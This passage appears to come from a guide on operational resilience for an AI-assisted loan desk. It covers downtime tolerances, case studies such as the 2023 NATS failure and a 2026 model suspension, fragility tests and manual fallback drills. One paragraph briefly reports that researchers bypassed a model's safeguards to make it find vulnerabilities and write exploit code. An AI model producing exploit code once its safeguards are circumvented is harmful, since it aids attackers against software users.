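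UK regulators also differ on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers risks to the bank itself and, for some firms, to the stability of the financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by three regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority also counts intolerable harm to a firm's clients. A large bank could probably survive a week without making new loans, but some applicants would lose a house after a day or two. The bank may concentrate on the shorter of its two tolerances, but it should still run tests with the longer one in mind, or it might prepare only for short disruptions.

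The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the limit. The limit should hold at peak times as well as on ordinary days. It applies to each disruption separately, so a desk that went down for 20 hours every week would never breach a 24-hour limit. The assessor should therefore track total downtime too.

### Plotting harm against hours

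The PRA suggests a simple way to find the limit: assume that the service is unavailable for a certain time, judge the impact, and lengthen the outage until the impact becomes intolerable. At the loan desk, the assessor could do it like this:

1. She chooses a harm that she can count, such as the number of applicants who lose a purchase because their loan decision came too late.
2. She assumes that the desk stops at its busiest time and estimates the harm after 12, 24 and 36 hours. Past delays, complaints and the deadlines in loan files all provide evidence.
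3. She plots the estimates and asks the bank's senior managers how much harm they would accept. This is a judgement, and the graph can't make it for them.
4. She repeats the estimates on the assumption that related services have failed too. An applicant who can neither get a loan decision nor reach her savings is worse off than one who has only one of these problems.

Suppose the estimates come out as follows.

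| Length of outage | Applicants who lose a purchase |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10 |
| 24 hours | 30 |
| 36 hours | 90 |

The downtime tolerance is 24 hours if the managers will accept up to 30 lost purchases, and 12 hours if they would accept only 10. In that second case, the bank has been relying on a tolerance twice as long as it should be.

Real harm often rises in steps. A buyer who must show proof of a loan by 5 pm on Friday has lost nothing at 4 pm, but loses the purchase if the system is still down at 5 pm. The regulators therefore let a firm express its tolerance as a point in time, such as the end of the day.

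### A separate limit for wrong answers

A limit in hours doesn't cover silent degradation, so the desk also needs a limit on wrong answers. Shelby recommends triggering the fallback when wrong answers reach that limit.

For the loan desk, a count of wrong decisions is a better limit than a number of hours. A late decision may still be right, but a bad loan stays on the bank's books after the software is fixed. Suppose the managers will accept no more than 20 wrong decisions from a single fault. The scorer decides 320 applications a day on its own. If its error rate on these rises to 5%, it makes 16 wrong decisions a day and reaches the limit in a day and a quarter.

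This limit is useful only if somebody checks the scorer often enough. With weekly checks, the scorer could make 80 wrong decisions before anyone noticed. The reviewers could use their 20 spare cases a day to recheck a random sample, but at a 5% error rate, the sample would contain no errors on about a third of days. The desk would do better to also add seeded test cases and monitor the inputs.

Once the desk reaches its limit on wrong answers, it should switch off the scorer and start counting the hours of downtime. The PRA accepts that carrying on can do more harm than suspending a service, for example when a firm can't be sure that its data are correct. A very strict limit on wrong answers causes more outages, so a bank that will not tolerate outages has to accept more wrong answers.

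### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

Engineers designed the flight-planning software at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, to stop rather than pass on bad data. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how it did so on 28 August 2023.

An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with international rules and listed waypoints, the named positions along a route. A European system added more waypoints and sent the plan to NATS, whose software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. The software rejected the first two candidates for the exit because they were not in the original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North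 Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

The primary system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on identical hardware. It took over, processed the same plan and disconnected too. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, NATS had no automatic processing left.

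The software had handled more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination. NATS had asked for software that could cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when it wrote the code. According to an addendum to the review, the 2018 version had a different check that would have sent the plan to a person and kept processing the others. That check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS could not have noticed because it didn't know the check had existed.

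| Local time | Time since failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stopped, and staff began entering flight data by hand |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | A limit of 360 flights an hour took effect |
| 12:20 | 3:48 | NATS cut the limit to 60 an hour |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data ran out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | NATS's engineers held a call with the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | 4:28 | NATS cut the limit to 30 an hour |
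| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumed |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last restrictions ended |

Controllers could carry on at first because their system always held flight data for the next four hours. But the stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 flight plans an hour, while the software handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The staff used most of their capacity to update flights already in the air.

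NATS told the review panel that after about two hours, there are too many changes for people to enter in time, so it would have to restrict flights even if it had stored more data. The four-hour buffer could therefore support only about two hours of normal service. An assessor should measure a buffer by how long it keeps the service acceptable, which can be much shorter than the time its data or stock would last.

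The repair took so long partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time the engineers reconnected the software, it received the plan again and stopped. It was a public holiday, so the specialist engineer was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS didn't contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that its engineers then found the solution within 30 minutes.

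Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call with the manufacturer began. If NATS had called at the end of the first hour, processing might have resumed at about 11:20, before the limit fell to 60 flights. This is a rough estimate, because NATS's earlier checks helped the manufacturer rule out other causes. Still, a firm with a two-hour buffer should not plan to wait four hours before calling the manufacturer. The assessor should add up the waiting times in a repair plan and compare the total with the recovery time objective.

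The failure caused no reported safety incidents, so stopping protected the controllers from bad data. But the panel thought the software should have been able to set the one plan aside and continue. The loan desk's scorer should likewise send an application it can't process to a reviewer and continue with the other 399.

### Six hours of failure and a week of harm

More than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. The last rerouted journeys ended the following weekend, and Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft on 4 September, a week after the failure.

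A failure of under two hours would probably have done little damage, because NATS might not have needed to restrict flights. The six-hour failure lasted more than three times as long and probably did far more than three times the harm. One outage isn't enough to plot how harm grows with downtime, but it's clear why harm would grow faster than downtime. The buffer hid the problem at first. Then aircraft and crews ended up in the wrong places, and on a busy holiday there were few empty seats for passengers whose flights had been cancelled.

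The harm also depended on when people heard about the problem. Airlines had their first call with NATS more than three hours after the failure, and some smaller airports learned of it from the news. Most of the airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have let them reduce the disruption. NATS worried that warning people about problems it might soon fix could also cause disruption. When the assessor estimates harm at the loan desk, she should therefore write down how soon she assumes applicants will hear of a delay, because an applicant who hears in the first hour may have time to try another lender.

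More staff could have slowed the growth of harm. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra people, on duty around the clock in the seven busiest months, to provide 80% of the software's capacity by hand. That would cost £10.75 million a year. If the extra staff could prevent all the harm, the spending would break even with one such failure every seven to nine years. But they could not prevent all of it, and NATS expected that so much manual entry would introduce more errors. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

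### Outages of hours and a suspension of weeks

A tolerance is easier to judge beside real events. The table compares the loan desk's 24 hours with failures of very different lengths.

| Event | Length | Compared with 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude outage, September 2026 | 2 hours 53 minutes | 12% |
| Grok outage, same morning | About 3.5 hours | 15% |
| UK flight-planning failure, 2023 | 5 hours 55 minutes | 25% |
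| Exchange Online outage, November 2026 | 23 hours 50 minutes | 99% |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A little over 18 days | More than 18 times |

The last case had a legal cause. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

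The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary had also confirmed that the controls were relaxed. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) gives the length of the outage as 19 days, the number of calendar days from 12 June to 1 July.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same. Either way, its customers lost the model for a reason unrelated to servers, and engineers could not have fixed the problem overnight.

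An equally long loss of provider X would overwhelm the loan desk. In 12 working days, 4,800 applications would arrive and the reviewers could decide 1,200 at most. The desk can wait out an interruption of a few hours. It needs reviewers who can take the urgent cases if the interruption lasts a day or two, and another model it has already tested if it lasts weeks.

Fable 5 was a mild example in some ways. It had been available for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models remained in service, so a firm could have gone back to an older one. An order covering all of a provider's models would have been much more serious.

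When the service returned, Anthropic had also added a filter to block the technique in the report, and the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. An assessor should therefore test a restored model before putting it back into use, even if its name is unchanged.

### Taleb's test for fragility

Two services can have the same downtime tolerance but fare very differently when an outage exceeds it. In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb bases his definition of fragility on this difference. He calls something fragile if one large shock hurts it more than many small shocks that add up to the same size. For example, a large stone can kill a person, while pebbles of the same total weight, thrown one at a time, do little harm.

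The assessor can test for this with the three estimates from the loan desk. She averages the harm at 12 and 36 hours and compares the result with the harm at 24 hours, which is halfway between them:

(10 + 90) ÷ 2 = 50

The average is 50 lost purchases, but a 24-hour outage causes only 30. If each extra hour added the same harm, the two figures would be equal. Harm therefore accelerates as an outage goes on, which makes the desk fragile to outage length.

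The desk will then lose more purchases to variable outages than to steady ones. It would lose 300 purchases in ten outages of 24 hours, but 500 in five outages of 12 hours and five of 36, although the total downtime is 240 hours in both cases. If a supplier reports only its average outage length, the bank cannot tell these cases apart.

The mathematics behind this is Jensen's inequality, which is more than a century old. Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady developed it further in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2013). They set a threshold beyond which harm matters most, and define fragility, roughly, as how much the average harm beyond that threshold rises when the disturbance becomes more variable.

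At the loan desk, the threshold could be the 30 lost purchases that the managers will accept. If every outage lasts 24 hours, losses never exceed it. If half last 12 hours and half last 36, the average is still 24 hours, but each long outage exceeds the threshold by 60 purchases. The variation alone therefore produces an average excess of 30 purchases per outage.

Taleb and Douady's main practical claim is that an assessor can detect fragility from the shape of the harm curve without knowing how likely each shock is. This is useful because nobody has good data on how often governments will suspend AI models. But the assessor still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on protection, because a service could be extremely fragile to an event that will almost certainly never happen.

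### The IMF's version for stress tests

In 2012 the International Monetary Fund published a version of the test for banks and public debt. The paper, *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, is by Taleb, Elie Canetti and colleagues. An ordinary stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in one bad scenario, such as a deep recession. The result can mislead if the recession turns out slightly worse than the scenario and losses accelerate. The paper therefore recommends running the test again with a milder and a harsher scenario, equally far from the original, and calculating:

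H = (outcome in the milder case + outcome in the harsher case) ÷ 2 − outcome in the original case

An outcome here is something the bank wants more of, such as capital, so a negative H is a sign of fragility. For the loan desk, lost purchases count as negative outcomes, so H = −50 − (−30) = −20.

The following comparison shows what a single stress test can miss.

| | Harm at 12 hours | Harm at 24 hours | Harm at 36 hours | H |
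|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan desk | 10 | 30 | 90 | −20 |
| Another desk | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

A test at 24 hours gives both desks the same result. But if a repair takes 12 hours longer than planned, the delay causes 60 units of extra harm at the loan desk and 10 at the other. The loan desk therefore has more reason to pay for a faster repair or to set its recovery time objective well below 24 hours.

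The paper presents H as a way to rank fragility, so H has no fixed pass mark. It also depends on the size of the step between scenarios. An assessor can compare two services only by using the same measure of harm and the same times for both.

She should also check whether errors in her estimates could change the answer. The loan desk's harm would not be accelerating if the true figure at 24 hours were at least 50 instead of 30, or if the figure at 36 hours were 50 or less instead of 90. Her estimates may well be off by 20%, but an error of that size would not reverse the result.

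Three points on the curve show how harm grows only near those points. In a very long outage, most applicants might go to other lenders in the first week, and each further day would then harm only new applicants. Harm would grow steadily from then on, even though it had accelerated on the second day. The assessor should repeat the test around three days and around two weeks, because real interruptions have lasted that long.

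### Objections to antifragility

Taleb's larger theory is about antifragility, his term for a system's ability to gain from disturbance, within limits. Muscles, for example, grow stronger with exercise but tear under too much weight. The theory is more controversial than the test for fragility.

One complaint is that the term "antifragile" is vague. Taleb applies it to muscles, restaurants, cities and evolution, and it is easy to call anything antifragile once it has survived. The mathematical definition partly answers this complaint because its users must name the disturbance, the harm and the range. For example, the vague claim that the loan desk is fragile becomes the claim that lost purchases accelerate between 12 and 36 hours of downtime, which evidence could refute.

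The definition, however, doesn't measure improvement. Suppose the desk's harm were 10, 30 and 40 at the three times. The outer figures would average 25, which is 5 below the middle figure, so H would be +5. By this test the desk would count as antifragile, since variable outages would harm it less than steady ones. But every outage would still do harm, and the calculation wouldn't show that the desk had learned from any of them. The mathematics supports the fragility test much better than the claim that systems improve through shocks.

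Antifragility also overlaps with older ideas about resilience. Taleb defines a resilient system as one that withstands a shock and stays the same, but many specialists use a wider definition that covers much of what he calls antifragility. The PRA counts adapting to disruptions and learning from them as part of operational resilience. David Woods, a safety researcher, includes a system's ability to keep adapting among the meanings of resilience in *Four Concepts for Resilience and the Implications for the Future of Resilience Engineering* (2015).

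Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replies in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications for the Practice of Risk Analysis* (2015) that antifragility does add something, because it draws attention to how performance changes over time and to the variation and risk a system needs in order to improve. That emphasis is reasonable, and it is why some organisations use drills as small, deliberate disturbances, but it doesn't require a new category of system.

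The air traffic case shows that failure does not necessarily lead to improvement. NATS had another major outage in December 2014, and the report on it described a serious lack of planning and coordination for such events. Nearly ten years later, the Civil Aviation Authority's panel was still recommending regular joint rehearsals. The 2021 software rewrite had also removed a check that would have kept the system running. NATS fixed the fault that stopped both systems in 2023, but only because people investigated it and changed the software.

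The moral objection is that a system as a whole may benefit from harm to some of its parts. Taleb's own example is the restaurant trade, which improves because bad restaurants close, although this harms their owners. He acknowledges the harm and argues that society should honour people who fail after taking risks that benefit others, and that nobody should be able to keep the gains from a risk while others bear the losses.

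That second condition is hard to meet. The 2023 fix made a repeat less likely, which helps future passengers, but people travelling that week bore much of the harm. One passenger stranded with her child spent £900 on a room, taxis, clothing and food, and the airline offered her only the value of the original flight. NATS could be penalised at most 1.25% of its regulated costs for delays, which the panel considered modest compared with the cost of the incident.

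The loan desk has the same problem on a smaller scale. An applicant who loses a house during an outage gains nothing if the bank handles the next outage better. The assessor should therefore record who bears the harm at each point on the curve, and count lessons for the bank separately from losses to its customers.

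## Testing whether people can take the work back

Reviewers can reduce the harm of an outage by deciding the most urgent applications by hand. So far, the assessor has relied on the bank's figure of 100 cases a day and assumed that the reviewers could open an application without the failed software. She now has to test both.

### What a working fallback needs

Five things must be in place at the moment the software stops.

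| Requirement | At the loan desk | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people | The reviewers on duty can decide at least the urgent applications | Several have left or are on holiday |
| Current skill | They can judge a routine application from its documents | They have handled only escalated cases for years |
| Access to data | They can open applications and credit records without the failed system | The only way into the files is through the scorer |
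| Authority to decide | They may approve a loan that has no score | Only an absent manager can waive the score |
| A signal to start | Somebody tells them to begin | Everyone waits, expecting the software to return in ten minutes |

All five requirements must be met, because a surplus of one can't make up for the lack of another. For example, twenty skilled reviewers can't decide anything if they can't open the files. If each requirement has a 90% chance of being met on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that all five are met is only about 59% (0.9⁵).

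A written plan is not evidence of any of them. It records what its writer expected at the time, and since then staff may have left, the bank may have changed its login system, and the manager named in the plan may have moved to another branch. Even an accurate plan can leave out how slow the fallback is. In September 2025, a telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* describes a letter in which an American Airlines executive said that two cut cables had affected both the primary and the secondary data paths. The aviation authority had another way to release flights from their gates, but it was extremely slow, and American cancelled more than 530 flights that day.

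A year later, after error messages appeared on a circuit serving air traffic control in Philadelphia, a contractor switched to the backup fibre line, as any plan would have required. A construction crew then accidentally cut that line, according to *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026).

The bank can decide in advance what signal starts manual work, such as the software being down for 30 minutes. Starting too early may waste effort on an outage that would have ended by itself, while starting too late loses time the bank can't recover. If the software degrades silently, there is no outage to time, so the signal has to be wrong answers exceeding the desk's limit.

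### A three-day outage at the loan desk

Suppose that all five requirements are met and the software is down for three working days. In that time 1,200 applications arrive and the reviewers decide 300, which leaves 900. Once the software is back, the desk can process 500 applications a day, because the reviewers' 100 cases are then only the 20% that the scorer escalates. But 400 new applications still arrive every day, so the backlog shrinks by only 100 a day and takes nine more days to clear. The general formula is:

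days to clear = days of outage × (arrivals − manual capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

For the loan desk, that is 3 × 300 ÷ 100 = 9. Every day of outage costs three days of recovery.

After the restart, the scorer could decide about 720 of the 900 waiting applications within minutes. The other 180 go to the reviewers, who can handle only 20 cases a day beyond the new escalations. An application that escalates just after the restart therefore waits 1.8 days, and the wait does not fall to 24 hours until four days later. The bank would understate the breach of its downtime tolerance if it measured the outage only until the software came back.

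The next table repeats the calculation with half the reviewers.

| | Full team | Half the team during the outage only | Half the team during and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by hand in three days | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Waiting when the software returns | 900 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Days to clear the backlog | 9 | 10.5 | It never clears |

In the last column, 80 escalated cases a day reach reviewers who can handle 50, so their queue grows by 30 a day even with the software running.

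Halving the team during the outage adds only a day and a half to the recovery, but the backlog counts every application equally, so recovery time doesn't show whether urgent applications were decided on time. Suppose 60 of each day's 400 applications need a decision the same day. The full team can decide 100 applications a day, which is enough to cover the urgent ones. Half the team can decide 50, so ten applicants a day miss their deadline. The reviewers also need to find the urgent applications without the software, so the desk should keep a list of deadlines outside it.

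Overtime shortens the recovery more if reviewers work it after the restart than during the outage. Handling 20 extra cases a day while the software is down cuts the recovery from nine days to 8.4. Handling 20 extra a day after it returns cuts the recovery to 4.5 days, because the scorer decides four other cases for every one the reviewers decide. The bank should use overtime during the outage only if the urgent applications require it.

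All of these results depend on the figure of 100 cases a day, which comes from ordinary days, when the reviewers handle escalated applications. Routine applications may be quicker to decide, but the reviewers would have to work without the summaries and read every payslip themselves. Only a trial can show which effect is larger.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all US departures for more than four hours because controllers could no longer rely on their radar and radio links.

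The cause was a routine upgrade from copper telephone lines to fibre-optic ones. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes the account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. When he came back on 13 November, the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a flood of signals spread across the network.

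The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that at times it disrupted both the controllers' primary and backup lines.

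L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the change from copper to fibre had made worse, in a statement quoted by FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says it worked exactly as configured and did not fail, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

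The evidence is also in dispute. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately and refused to hand over its logs, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris replied that the logs had been available to FAA officials at its headquarters since 14 November, Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. The FAA's analysis is still preliminary, and Bedford said the agency had been unable to interview the technician. Both companies have a reason to avoid blame, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old equipment. But the FAA and L3Harris agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, and we can judge how well the human fallback performed without knowing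 who caused the flood.

Officials have said the same type of device had been added to the network at least 68 times without problems. That record offers limited reassurance because, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, 68 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, and the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers.

The timeline below combines the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* with IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*.

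| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3:30 pm (FAA) or 3:36 pm (Duffy) | The technical trouble began |
| About 3:54 pm | The FAA ordered departing aircraft to stay on the ground |
| 7:05 pm | 827 flights had diverted, 670 of them back to where they started |
| 8:15 pm | Departures resumed |

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely. The fallback was adequate for that task. Controllers noticed that their data were inconsistent, and within about 25 minutes the FAA had used its authority to stop departures across the country. Republic World's *US Lifts Nationwide FAA Ground Stop After Telecom Outage* describes a briefing in which Duffy credited trained pilots and controllers and established procedures. Stopping departures also made the task smaller as the evening went on, and by the time of the briefing fewer than 400 aircraft were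 still flying.

Medical, law enforcement and military flights continued, but normal service collapsed. The FAA counted about 12,462 airline cancellations that day, not all of them caused by the ground stop. Reuters counted more than 18,000 over three days. If the two counts are comparable, about three in ten cancellations came after the day of the failure, while airlines were moving aircraft and crews back to where they needed them.

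The event shows that a fallback can protect safety while restoring almost none of the service. It doesn't show that the controllers could have landed 3,500 aircraft without radio or radar, because some frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. Such a limited fallback may be a reasonable choice where, as in the UK air traffic failure, a full manual backup would cost too much. An assessor should record whether a fallback is meant to protect safety or restore service, because a bank that reads "manual procedures available" in a plan may expect normal lending when the loan desk's fallback is only for deciding urgent cases in time.

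### US hospitals in the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Engineers couldn't repair them over the internet, so somebody had to go to each machine.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals from the outside. They used their existing system for detecting ransomware attacks, which contacts hospitals' internet-facing computers and records which ones answer. Every three hours it scanned the hospitals' internet addresses, and every two and a half hours it contacted the interfaces that other software uses to request patient records. The researchers counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that answered was at least two standard deviations from its level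 in the previous two weeks, or if the hospital's records interface stopped answering.

By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34.0%) had disruptions immediately after the update. Chance can't explain most of them, because the records interfaces averaged 6 interruptions a day in the two weeks before the update and had 128 on the day itself.

The researchers then worked out what each of the nearly 1,100 interrupted services did.

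| Kind of service | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 21.8% | Access to scans, fetal monitoring |
| Operational | 169 | 15.4% | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | 57.5% | Donation pages, test systems |

Half of the affected records interfaces were back within 5.1 hours. For the address scans, the paper reports that 58.1% recovered within six hours and 7.8% took more than 48. It calls these shares of services, but they are probably shares of hospitals, because the underlying counts, 321 and 43, give those percentages when divided by the 553 hospitals that the scans identified. A hospital that had prepared for the typical outage would have been ready for about six hours of manual work, but 43 hospitals apparently needed more than two days.

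The study can't show how many patients were harmed. A scan from outside can't detect whether a nurse had a paper chart to work from, and a hospital's records system may have kept running internally while its outside interface didn't respond. Tully and colleagues cite earlier research that links downtime procedures to more medical errors, and they note that hospitals often prepare poorly for them, but they also say that general evidence on how such downtime affects patients is lacking. To measure the harm, researchers would need to compare treatment records from the affected hospitals with records from ordinary days and from hospitals that stayed online.

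The 34.0% figure may not apply to all US hospitals either. Every hospital in the study used records software from one company, Epic, and the method has trouble measuring services in the cloud or behind firewalls. The researchers think hospitals with less sophisticated networks may be overrepresented.

Such a fallback created extra work at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts. The update crashed 45,000 of its computers, and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *checking in on mass general brigham two years after the crowdstrike outage*. Afterwards they rushed to update the electronic records. If each computer took ten minutes to repair, 100 technicians would have needed 75 hours to finish. After a three-day outage, the loan desk would need 25 hours of staff time to enter 300 manual decisions at five minutes each, and the nine-day recovery doesn't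 include that time.

### Running a drill

The best test of the fallback is to switch the software off without warning and see what happens. The assessor can do this at the loan desk as follows.

1. She sets safe limits. The drill lasts four hours at most, and a manager who knows about it can end it at once if an urgent application is about to miss its deadline. Engineers first confirm that they can restore the software quickly.
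2. She uses the dependency map to decide what to switch off. To imitate an outage at provider X, she blocks access to all three of the desk's systems. If she blocked only the scorer, the reviewers would still have summaries that they would lose in a real outage.
3. She tells as few people as possible. The reviewers and their shift leader must not know, or they may cancel meetings and print files in advance. The bank's security team should know, so that it doesn't respond to an attack that isn't happening.
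4. She measures the time to start, the throughput, the error rate and the recovery.

An announced rehearsal is a sensible first step if the reviewers have never worked without the software. It can teach them the procedure, but it can't test the signal to start manual work.

Suppose the drill goes as follows, in an eight-hour working day.

| Measure | How she measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start | From the switch-off to the first decision by hand | 1.5 hours |
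| Throughput | Decisions an hour after that | 8 (20 in the remaining 2.5 hours) |
| Error rate | A second reviewer decides each case again without seeing the first decision | 1 in 20 |
| Recovery | From the restart until the desk has cleared the backlog and recorded every decision | About 2 days |

The desk's real manual capacity is then about 64 applications a day, well below the 100 in the bank's figures and only just enough for the 60 urgent ones. On the first day of an outage, the reviewers would lose an hour and a half and decide only 52, so eight urgent applicants would miss their deadline. The backlog after three days would be 1,020 instead of 900, a proportionally much smaller change than the fall in manual capacity.

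She should break down the time to start by stage. Perhaps the reviewers noticed the problem in 10 minutes, spent 50 finding a manager who could authorize them to approve loans without a score, and took 30 to open and decide the first file. The bank could remove most of the longest delay by giving the shift leader that authority. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten it.

One drill gives only a rough error rate. If reviewers make one error in 20 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. To narrow that range, the assessor can combine the results of several drills, or have the reviewers also decide past applications whose right answers she already knows.

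The drill delays applicants. In four hours, 200 applications arrive and the reviewers decide 20, so 180 are waiting at the restart. The scorer can decide about 144 of them straight away. The other 36 take the reviewers roughly three hours, so nobody should come near the 24-hour limit. A drill that would push applicants past that limit is too long.

Some services, such as fetal monitoring and radar, should never face an unannounced switch-off. Their staff can practise on a simulator, or work from the backup while the live system keeps running. The loan desk could do the same by giving reviewers copies of real applications and letting only the software's decisions count. This is safer, but reviewers may work differently because they know their mistakes have no consequences.

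A four-hour drill also can't show how people perform on the third day, when they are tired and the complaints have begun. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals that fall back on downtime procedures after a cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average. The loan desk would need another model for an interruption that long, but the reviewers would still have to cover urgent cases until the bank switched to it.

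Silent degradation requires a separate drill because the software stays on. The assessor can seed test cases for which the scorer displays the wrong decision, then time how long it takes someone to ask for the scorer to be switched off. If nobody asks by the end of the day, the manual fallback would not have started in a real failure, however quickly the reviewers can work.

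## Checking for complacency and lost skill

A drill can show that the reviewers missed a wrong answer or worked slowly, but not why. Complacent reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes they could still spot, such as a misread payslip, while reviewers who have lost skill do look but no longer recognise the mistake, or take much longer to find it.

Complacency causes harm while the software is running, whereas most of the harm from skill decay comes when it stops. The two problems also need different remedies, because a refresher course would do little for a reviewer who knows how to read a payslip but trusts the summary instead. Complacency can also lead to skill decay, since a reviewer who never opens the payslips gets no practice at reading them.

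### Bainbridge's argument

Both problems are older than AI. Bainbridge described them in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily work that would have kept operators in practice, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after years of watching a machine.

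The loan desk only partly fits this description. Its reviewers decide 80 escalated applications a day, so they get plenty of practice at hard cases. But they no longer decide routine cases or read a whole file without a summary, and they would have to do both in an outage.

Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The loan desk could have the same problem if its best reviewers joined before the software and nobody hired since has ever decided a routine application unaided. The fallback would then get worse as those reviewers retired, even if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

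Her case against relying on people as monitors is just as strong. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick an on-screen box marked "income checked" without taking in the income figure.

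### Experiments on complacency

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies. About ten years later, a group at the Catholic University of America measured complacency directly. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand in a computer flight simulator while software watched four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block had sixteen faults. The software corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others. The researchers had told the participants that the software was not completely reliable.

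For one group, the software was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, the number of faults it caught alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with variable software did better in all 11 blocks after that. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. The reliability level of the constant software made no significant difference, although the subgroups were too small to rule one out. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-software group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

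*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Again, after about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose software varied in reliability. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the software's reliability made no difference.

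Complacency seems to be partly a way of dividing attention. People with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working well without them, which is sensible most of the time. An assessor who tests reviewers in a quiet room with nothing else to do will therefore probably overestimate their performance. She should test them during ordinary work, including on busy days.

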